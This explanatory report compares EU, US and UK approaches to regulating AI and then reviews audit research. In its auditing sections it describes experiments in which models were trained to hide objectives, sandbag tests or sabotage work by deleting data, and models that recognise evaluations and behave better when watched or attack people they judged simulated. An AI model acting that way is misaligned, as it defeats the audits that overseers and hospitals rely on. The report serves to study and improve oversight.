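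Section A includes toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Their manufacturers must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, as well as those of the relevant product law. Section B includes aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment, and hardly any of the AI Act applies to these directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's law, so an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for new aviation rules to learn its AI duties.

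The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the law on machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

### A factory robot before and after the move

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot arm with a camera and software, trained on images, that stops the arm when a person comes too close. Suppose also that the machinery law requires an outside check of this system, as it does for some safety functions that use machine learning.

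The stopping software is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The 2026 amendment made this test clearer. AI that only makes a robot faster or more convenient has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. For example, software that plans the arm's path to save time could qualify if a bad plan might make the arm hit someone.

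Under Section A, the manufacturer would have had to follow both the machinery law and the AI Act. The AI Act would have required risk management, checks on the training data, technical documents, automatic logs, clear instructions, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. The manufacturer would also have needed a quality management system, a plan for monitoring the robots after sale, and a way to report serious incidents. It could have combined much of this paperwork with what the machinery law already required.

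Under Section B, the AI Act does little more than set the test for whether the software is high-risk. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts and the Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports.

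| | Section A (before) | Section B (now) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the AI requirements | AI Act, alongside the machinery law | Machinery law, once the Commission has added them |
| Inspectors | Normally the machinery authority | The machinery authority |
| Technical standards | Standards under both laws | AI Act standards until machinery standards for AI exist |
| Duties of the factory using the robot | AI Act duties on oversight, logs and telling workers | None from the AI Act; workplace safety law still applies |
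| Fines | AI Act ceilings | Penalties that each country sets under the machinery law |

The robot will probably keep the same inspectors, because the AI Act already made each Section A product's own authority responsible for enforcement. The move mainly changes which rules the inspectors enforce.

The rules for the manufacturer should end up similar, since the Commission must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but the rules for the factory may not. Under the AI Act, an employer using the robot would have had to keep the AI's logs, tell workers about it and assign competent people to oversee it. The Commission does not have to carry these duties over into the machinery law, which mostly binds manufacturers and sellers. Other EU law requires employers to provide safe equipment and training, but it is much older than the AI Act and has no specific rules for AI.

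The Commission could also be late with the delegated acts. Europe's standards bodies have already missed their deadlines for the AI Act, and if the Commission misses its deadline, the robot's software will have no AI-specific requirements after August 2028, only the machinery law's general ones. If the machinery standards are late, the amendment lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but it has no backup for late delegated acts.

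Even so, the rules for machinery are firmer than those for aviation, which was in Section B from the start. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements "into account", and the amendment sets no date for it. Anyone proposing to move another product to Section B should therefore specify whether they mean the machinery version or the aviation version.

### Why medical devices stayed in Section A

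The Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 in favour of moving medical devices too, according to Medical Device Network. One observer quoted in the article welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition".

The device industry had lobbied for the change. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, its trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. The device law already requires the company to show that the software works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding any meaningful safety check. It makes the same argument about continuous glucose monitors, where the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device.

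The Council disagreed and wanted the AI Act to keep applying directly to devices, with the device law shaping how manufacturers comply in practice. MedTech Europe acknowledged that the Council's position had prevailed. The adopted regulation justifies parallel rules on the grounds that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders, and is meant to complement the product laws.

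Both sides have a point about the cancer software. A good clinical study is strong evidence that it finds tumours, and paperwork about training data cannot replace one. But a good average result can hide poor results for one group of patients or one brand of microscope scanner, and the AI Act's data requirements make the manufacturer check for this. If the device regulator already requires this check, the AI Act should add little work, provided that the manufacturer can submit the evidence once for both. If not, the AI Act adds a useful check. The industry's complaint is therefore strongest where two assessors want the same evidence in different formats or at different times.

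The question is still open because the Commission adopted a separate proposal to reform the device laws on 16 December 2025 (Council of the EU, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, 2026). The proposal would also amend the list in Annex I of the AI Act, according to its full title (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, says the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in devices.

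The Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. According to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the committee kept most of the Commission's text. TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members are paid for independent checks and would lose business if there were fewer of them. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text before the proposal can become law. Medical devices remain in Section A for now, but a manufacturer preparing for 2028 can't be sure they will still be there.

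### How the EU will settle the remaining overlaps

For product laws that stay in Section A, the amendment offers a narrower option than moving the whole law. The Commission can exempt particular products from particular AI Act requirements if the product law gives equivalent or better protection on the same point and the exemption does not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

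For the chest-scan tool, the Commission might decide that the seller need not follow the AI Act's rules on risk management, because the device law already has detailed ones. If the device law had no equivalent rule on whether the training data represent the patients, the AI Act's requirement would still apply. This is a sensible way to remove duplication, but the result depends almost entirely on what counts as "equivalent", because two laws can both require "risk management" and involve quite different amounts of work.

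When the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026, press reports said the Commission would settle such overlaps through implementing acts, which national officials supervise. The adopted text instead requires delegated acts, which the Parliament can veto. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend this by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore not be final until February 2028, six months before the rules for products begin.

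| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts on overlaps |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements begin for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for AI in Section A products; the machinery law's AI requirements must apply by now |

All the original Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The amendment attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready on time. It also lets the notified bodies that already assess Section A products assess AI for 18 months from July 2026. This temporary power ends about six months before the product rules start, and by then those bodies will need a designation under the AI Act itself.

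If the seller lawfully puts one copy of the chest-scan tool on the market before August 2028, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This avoids forcing hospitals to throw out working equipment. It also gives the seller a reason to avoid big improvements, since a significant change triggers all the new duties at once.

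### What industry says it costs, and who objects

German politicians and companies pushed hardest for the changes. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives he would try to exempt industrial AI "where possible". DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, welcomed the machinery exemption but called the deal a missed opportunity for medical technology. It said 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are start-ups or small and medium-sized firms, and that they would still face overlapping obligations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, called the postponed deadlines the "bare minimum".

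The 95% figure measures how many companies are small, not how much the overlap burdens them. The worry is plausible, because a small company has fewer people to share the paperwork. To test it, someone would have to take a few devices through both procedures and record the hours spent on work that the device law did not already require. The public argument over the amendment relied much more on general claims about burdens than on such measurements.

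BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, told Bracy that the amendment removed critical AI systems from the rules and allowed future delegated acts that could undermine current safeguards. The first complaint is a little too strong for machinery, because the Commission must by law restore comparable requirements. The second is fairer, because although the law forbids the Commission to lower the overall level of protection, the Commission is the first to judge whether it has done so, and consumer groups would have to persuade the Parliament, the Council or a court to overrule it.

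### The American plan: existing regulators only

In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to rely almost entirely on existing powers to regulate AI. Its *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommends that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Existing regulators with expertise in the subject would oversee AI in particular sectors, alongside industry-led standards. Congress would also set up regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI applications under relaxed or adapted rules.

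The framework would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law.

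Together, these recommendations work well for a chest-scan tool, because the federal device regulator already knows how to assess it and its seller would not have to satisfy fifty different state laws on AI. The developer of the underlying model would get much less oversight, since no new federal body would write safety rules for the developer, no existing sector regulator has it as a main responsibility, and states could not regulate its development work. Agencies with economy-wide powers, such as those that police deceptive business practices, could still act against the developer, but those powers are better suited to punishing false claims than to setting tests that a model must pass.

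The White House partly recognised this problem. The framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. But it does not recommend giving any agency the power to stop a model's release.

Congress has not enacted the framework, and senators drafting AI legislation soon went beyond it. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, as the White House wanted. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

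On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance for Congress to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the negotiations had stalled. Even lawmakers who favour federal action disagree about whether existing regulators are enough. Three bills now before Congress would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which contradicts the framework's main recommendation.

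### Britain's five principles

Britain adopted a similar approach earlier. In 2023 the government decided against a general AI law and a new AI regulator. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and get it put right.

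The principles have no legal force, so a regulator that thinks an AI system is unfair has to find a breach of a law it already enforces. The government considered legally requiring regulators to have regard to the principles but started without such a duty. In 2024 it instead asked leading regulators to publish their plans. The Labour government elected that year promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to create them by the end of 2025.

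Several British regulators would oversee the hospital's patient-message assistant. The medicines regulator would decide whether it counts as a medical device. The data protection regulator would look at how the supplier handles patients' messages, and the care regulator inspects the hospital. Each knows its own subject, but none is responsible for the whole assistant, and a patient whose chest pain the assistant missed might not know where to complain.

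Regulators are still working out the details. In September 2026 the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, which makes recommendations for a future framework. Healthcare is one of the fields where British regulators have the most experience with software, so other sectors may well take longer to work out their own rules.

Regulators can adapt a principle to a new technology without waiting for Parliament, which is an advantage when models change every few months. But a supplier can't tell in advance what "appropriate transparency" requires. Technical standards could supply that detail, and an auditor could check against them, but for most uses of AI they don't exist yet.

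### Arguments for sector regulators

A sector regulator knows what counts as a good result in its field. If the hospital's assistant sends more messages to nurses, it will miss fewer heart attacks, but nurses will spend more time on indigestion. Someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one heart attack, and a health regulator is far better placed to do that than an office that also deals with hiring tools and self-driving lorries.

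The same model can also be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. An error rate of 1% might be fine for suggesting films and unacceptable for passing on reports of chest pain. A general framework has to rely on broad categories such as "high-risk", which will always include some trivial systems and miss some serious ones. A sector regulator can set a separate limit for each use.

Using existing powers also saves time. A new agency would need a law, a budget, staff and probably several years of court cases to settle how far its authority extends. Regulators of medicine or aviation already have routines for inspections, recalls and accident reports, and companies take their letters seriously. This doesn't mean that those regulators have used their powers well on AI or have enough people who understand it.

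Finally, a company in a single sector deals with one regulator. MedTech Europe makes this argument for medical devices, and it is a good one for a firm that sells only those.

### Arguments against leaving it to them

Some uses of AI don't belong to any one sector. A companionship chatbot is neither a medical device nor a financial product, though a lonely user may rely on it more than on a doctor. Employers in every industry use AI hiring tools. The EU's general AI law lists employment and education as high-risk areas partly because no product regulator would otherwise cover them.

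Sector regulators can also give conflicting instructions. A health regulator may want the hospital's supplier to test whether the assistant misses more heart attacks in some ethnic groups, while data protection law discourages the supplier from collecting data on ethnicity. The EU's 2026 amendment deals with this conflict for all sectors. It allows companies to use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, on conditions that include tight security, no transfer to others and deletion afterwards. Separate regulators would have to negotiate a similar exception, and they might lack the legal power to make one.

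Supporters of a general AI law and supporters of sector regulation both argue that the other approach duplicates work, and which is right depends on how many sectors a company sells in. A device manufacturer sells in one sector, so a general law gives it a second set of rules to follow. The developer of a general-purpose model has customers in every sector, so a dozen regulators might each ask it the same questions. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of one system costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. If ten sector regulators each ordered one for the same model, the total would be $3 million to $6 million for what may be mostly the same work.

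General-purpose models cause the hardest problem, because a fault in one model can affect hospitals, banks and airlines together, while each regulator sees only the incidents in its own sector. If a fault causes an average of 0.3 serious incidents a year in each of ten sectors, and the incidents are independent, a given regulator has about a 4% chance of seeing two or more in a year and starting to suspect a pattern. The chance that at least one of the ten regulators does is about 31%. An office that collected the reports from all ten sectors would expect three incidents a year and would have about an 80% chance of seeing two or more.

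Those numbers are invented, and the advantage shrinks if one sector has most of the accidents. The office would also need to know which model each product used, and the seller of a chest-scan tool might not tell its customers. Still, a medical or banking regulator can't find a pattern in reports it never receives, however well it knows its field.

A sector regulator that finds a fault may still be unable to fix it. It can ban the hospital's assistant or the chest-scan tool, but it cannot make the developer retrain the model, and other products built on the same model will keep running elsewhere.

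### Combining sector regulators with a central office

Most of these objections apply to a system that has only sector regulators. The obvious answer is to have sector regulators oversee how AI is used and a central body oversee developers. There are several versions of this approach.

The weakest is a coordinating office that collects incident reports, lends out technical experts and helps regulators agree on definitions. Britain planned such a central function alongside its five principles. The office could spot the pattern across ten sectors and share one set of test results with all of them. It would depend on developers' goodwill for everything else, unless a law gave it power to demand information.

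The EU's version is stronger because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also has sole authority under the AI Act over most systems that a developer builds on its own model. The exceptions mainly protect sector supervision. They include AI in products listed in Annex I, AI in critical infrastructure, and financial AI that banking supervisors oversee. National authorities supervise these systems.

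The two levels need a way to exchange information. If an authority investigating a high-risk chest-scan tool cannot get the facts it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must share what it considers relevant within 30 days. An authority can also ask the AI Office to act against a system under the Office's own supervision. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, during which a supplier that updates its software every two weeks could release eight more versions. National authorities might get answers sooner if the AI Office kept test results for the main models ready to share.

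New York's RAISE Act places an office for frontier developers inside an existing sector regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whatever industry their customers are in. The office can draw on the department's experience of supervising powerful companies, and the state doesn't have to build an agency from scratch. The office will still need to hire people who can evaluate AI models, because knowing how to examine a bank's accounts is little help with that. If Congress followed the White House framework and barred states from regulating AI development, the office could lose much of its work.

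The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary version, a review of frontier models set up by an executive order of June 2026. A voluntary review can start quickly, and this one can handle classified information about weapons, which few sector regulators could. But the developers most likely to decline are those with something to hide or a launch date to meet, and when they decline, a hospital regulator has no federal findings to use.

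Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposed a bill that would have created a permanent AI Safety Board. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked it at the end of September. A single senator can block a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, so the objection is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for it. Two weeks before the objection, Warner had argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing its race with China. He has promised to keep pushing the bill.

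## Experiments on auditor independence and on what auditors can find

A sector regulator with few AI specialists would have to rely on auditors' reports, usually paid for by the audited companies. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat relied on reports paid for in this way. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial, run with that regulator, that tested a different arrangement and measured whether auditors told the truth. Other researchers have since deliberately built flaws into AI models to test whether auditors can find them.

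### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would cost about $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

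The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the ordinary system. For the other 233 they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
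- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The more accurate half got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

They scored accuracy by taking the gap between the auditor's reading and the re-check for each pollutant, dividing it by the standard deviation of the re-checks so that pollutants with different units counted equally, and averaging the results. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some plants under the ordinary system, which those plants' auditors did not expect. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, across all pollutants.

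| | Auditor's report | Re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | about 85% | about 56% |
| Reformed audits | about 67% | about 62% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In ordinary audits, 73% of the readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% in the re-checks. A reading in that range passes without looking suspiciously good. Under the reform, 39% of audit readings and 14% of re-check readings fell in that range, so some auditors were still making up numbers.

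Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and a given firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reform. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors signing up for the reformed system. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, but the ordinary system gave them little reason to do it.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off power in less than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten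 times the limit.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for much of it, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

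The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but nobody randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no re-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants weren't assigned auditors at random. They also warn that over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might collude with the auditors.

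### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's ordinary auditors had to be certified and rotated, and could lose their certificates, but they still reported falsely on a large scale. The White House accord requires none of these safeguards. AI auditors may have more to lose than a small pollution-testing firm, because a few well-known organisations do most of the auditing and a scandal would hurt them. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a concentrated market, but they add that the American financial crisis suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

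Random assignment and central payment, the levy model, could transfer to AI fairly directly. One adjustment would be to make assignments longer, because a pollution auditor spends about a day on each visit, while a frontier auditor may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. For the same reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for more than one year.

Re-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. A technician can take a second sample from the same chimney for a modest fee and compare it with a legal limit. Similarly, a second auditor could re-check the hospital's patient-message assistant by running new messages through the same version. But a developer's security can't be measured with a single reading, so a re-check would mean repeating much of the audit. There is also usually no legal limit to compare the result with, and a bonus for accuracy makes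 sense only if somebody knows the right answer.

The plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty, and hardly at all elsewhere. An honest AI audit that goes only to a board committee may therefore change very little.

### Planting a flaw in a model

Researchers can test auditors by planting a flaw in a model, so that the right answer is known. One group trains the model to have a hidden objective or habit, and usually trains it not to admit this. A second group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates the model with fixed tools and a time limit, then reports what it thinks is wrong. The researchers compare the report with the planted flaw to see what the auditors missed, which they can't do in a real audit.

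Anthropic ran a well-known auditing experiment in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that grades it, whether or not this served the user, and to conceal that objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four auditing teams found the objective. This was encouraging because it showed that people could find an objective that a model had learned to hide. But with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

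*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, in which the auditors did badly. They had to detect sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. A team of three or four auditors received five models, two of them sandbagging and three harmless. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had labelled all five harmless.

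The extra training was still useful. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It was an unreliable way to catch sandbaggers because some harmless models improved too. But an auditor assessing how dangerous a model could be mainly needs to know its real ability, and can measure that without determining whether the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging which arises in other ways may be harder to remove. Their study had only one team of auditors and a handful of models. The people who built the models were also trying to fool the auditors, so the game resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than an audit of one that made a mistake.

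Auditors do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly in under two hours. Random guessing would do this one time in 32. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected about 2,100 conversations and scored the incriminating ones correctly, but its averages and overall summary obscured them. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. This researcher is one of the paper's authors and does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, so the result shows how well the company's method works when the company applies it itself.

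### Automated auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start afresh each time, so researchers can compare methods properly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that solved the company's 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so these figures may overstate its ability. A second AI auditor, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read through the many conversations it flagged.

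Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or excessive deference to users, into four models by different methods. Their AI investigator could question a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the researchers counted it as successful if any guess was right.

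The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. The success rate depended at least as much on how the researchers had trained the model being investigated. It averaged 51% across all tools on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points on the hardest group.

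The results complicate the case for giving auditors deeper access. Tools that examine a model's internal calculations helped with some models, but the best black-box tools did better overall. One model was skeptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned a specific law. The investigator noticed this in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, in eight with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, and in 15 with the prompt-writing helper. With another model, which cheated on programming tests, the internal tool pointed towards programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. Deeper access may therefore not help an auditor who can't interpret what it reveals. Still, the most useful method in the sandbagging game was further training, which black-box access does not allow.

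These success rates are generous in one respect, since an auditor who gave a company ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would not be convincing, and the set contains no harmless models to test for false alarms. But the rates may also be too low, because the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed. The models it investigated were also old.

The value of a clean audit depends on the auditor's detection rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of such flaws, the chance that a model with a clean report has one falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the auditor finds 22%, it falls only to about 8%. Without some estimate of the detection rate, a hospital can't tell how much a clean report lowers the risk.

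### An examination for auditors

A certifier that tests auditors on models with planted faults should include some harmless models, without saying how many. It could borrow its scoring rules from the sandbagging game, which the auditors could win only by assigning a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each harmless model. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. Under these rules, an applicant would fail by accusing every model, or by guessing well without being able to explain why.

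The examination would have to be fairly long. If passing required finding 70% of the flaws, an auditor who typically finds half of them would pass a test with ten flawed models 17% of the time by luck. With twenty flawed models, this drops to 6%, while an auditor who typically finds 80% of flaws would pass 91% of the time. But the team in the sandbagging game spent 48 person-hours on each model. At that pace, twenty flawed models would take one person nearly six months, and the harmless models would add to that. Automated tools should shorten this considerably, and the certifier could let applicants bring their own tools.

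The certifier would also need new models for each round. Sheshadri and colleagues have published theirs, so auditors can practice on them, but they wouldn't work as a secret exam. Some exam questions could cover documents instead of models. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor has to use the records of the work to identify claims that were deliberately corrupted in AI-written research reports. A certifier could do the same with mock training logs and safety reports, which would be closer to much of what a frontier auditor reads.

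A score would help compare applicants but would not measure their success rate in real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training. Flaws that a hostile team has deliberately hidden may be harder to find.

An examination also can't show whether an auditor will be honest afterwards. Gujarat's auditors could presumably have passed a test in measuring waste water. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying an inspector changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. An oversight body could try this in AI by having a developer secretly include a flawed model in a real audit. But someone at the developer would have to know, and could warn the auditor.

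### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often recognise tests, so they may behave differently in an audit than in use, contrary to the assumption so far. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes a more specific figure from Anthropic's own report on the model. In 43% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated audit, the model's internal calculations linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or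 by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers can't correct for an effect without knowing its size and direction.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. An auditor who ran only the second version would have reported about a fifth of the rate found in the first. For the previous version of the model, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task.

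Suppose the assistant in the hospital's audit suspected a test in 96% of the 300 messages behind the 1% limit, and the auditor disregarded all of those it suspected. With only 12 messages left, the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 22%. This calculation is very pessimistic, because UK AISI's figure comes from alignment evaluations, which often put a model in a contrived situation. A real patient's question about chest pain gives the model much less reason for suspicion. The original limit may also hold up reasonably well if the model suspects a test just as often in ordinary use.

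Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, advise evaluators to take it seriously even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated. In their experiments, Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking weren't real, and a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it outside a test. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test, so this recognition reduces the value of an audit that finds a problem less than the value of one that finds nothing.

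Auditors should therefore report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and run some tasks both with and without telling the model it is being tested. The difference will probably understate how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, because the model may also recognise some unlabelled runs as tests. Auditors can also examine records of real use, which contain fewer signs of a test, but the requests that matter most for safety may be too rare to appear in them.

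## Audit rules in force: New York hiring tools and EU online platforms

Two laws already make companies hire outsiders to audit their algorithms. New York City has enforced its law on hiring software since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first reports in late 2024. Under both laws the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the ordinary audit system.

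### Which hiring tools New York covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

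Suppose a New York hospital uses software to score applications for nursing jobs. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies if the hospital relies only on the score, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law does not apply if the hospital's managers treat the score as one of several equal factors. The hospital itself judges how much weight the score carries, and a rejected applicant has no formal way to challenge that judgement. The software's vendor has no duty to get an audit.

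### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is a division. For each group of applicants, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share that the tool passes to the next stage, and then calculates:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If the hospital's tool passes 120 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, the selection rates are 60% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

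American employment regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination that may need investigating. The hospital's tool, at 0.67, is well below that. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the hospital can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure in court. That risk gives the hospital a strong incentive to conclude that Local Law 144 doesn't cover its tool.

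A high ratio is also no evidence that the tool finds good nurses. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

### Who may audit a hiring tool

The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor and have no financial stake in either. The law requires no licence, exam or accreditation. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 and found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Some employers had another of their own departments do early audits and considered that independent enough. Some interviewees advised their clients on how to reduce bias. Others thought an auditor should never give advice, and two of them avoided calling themselves auditors for that reason.

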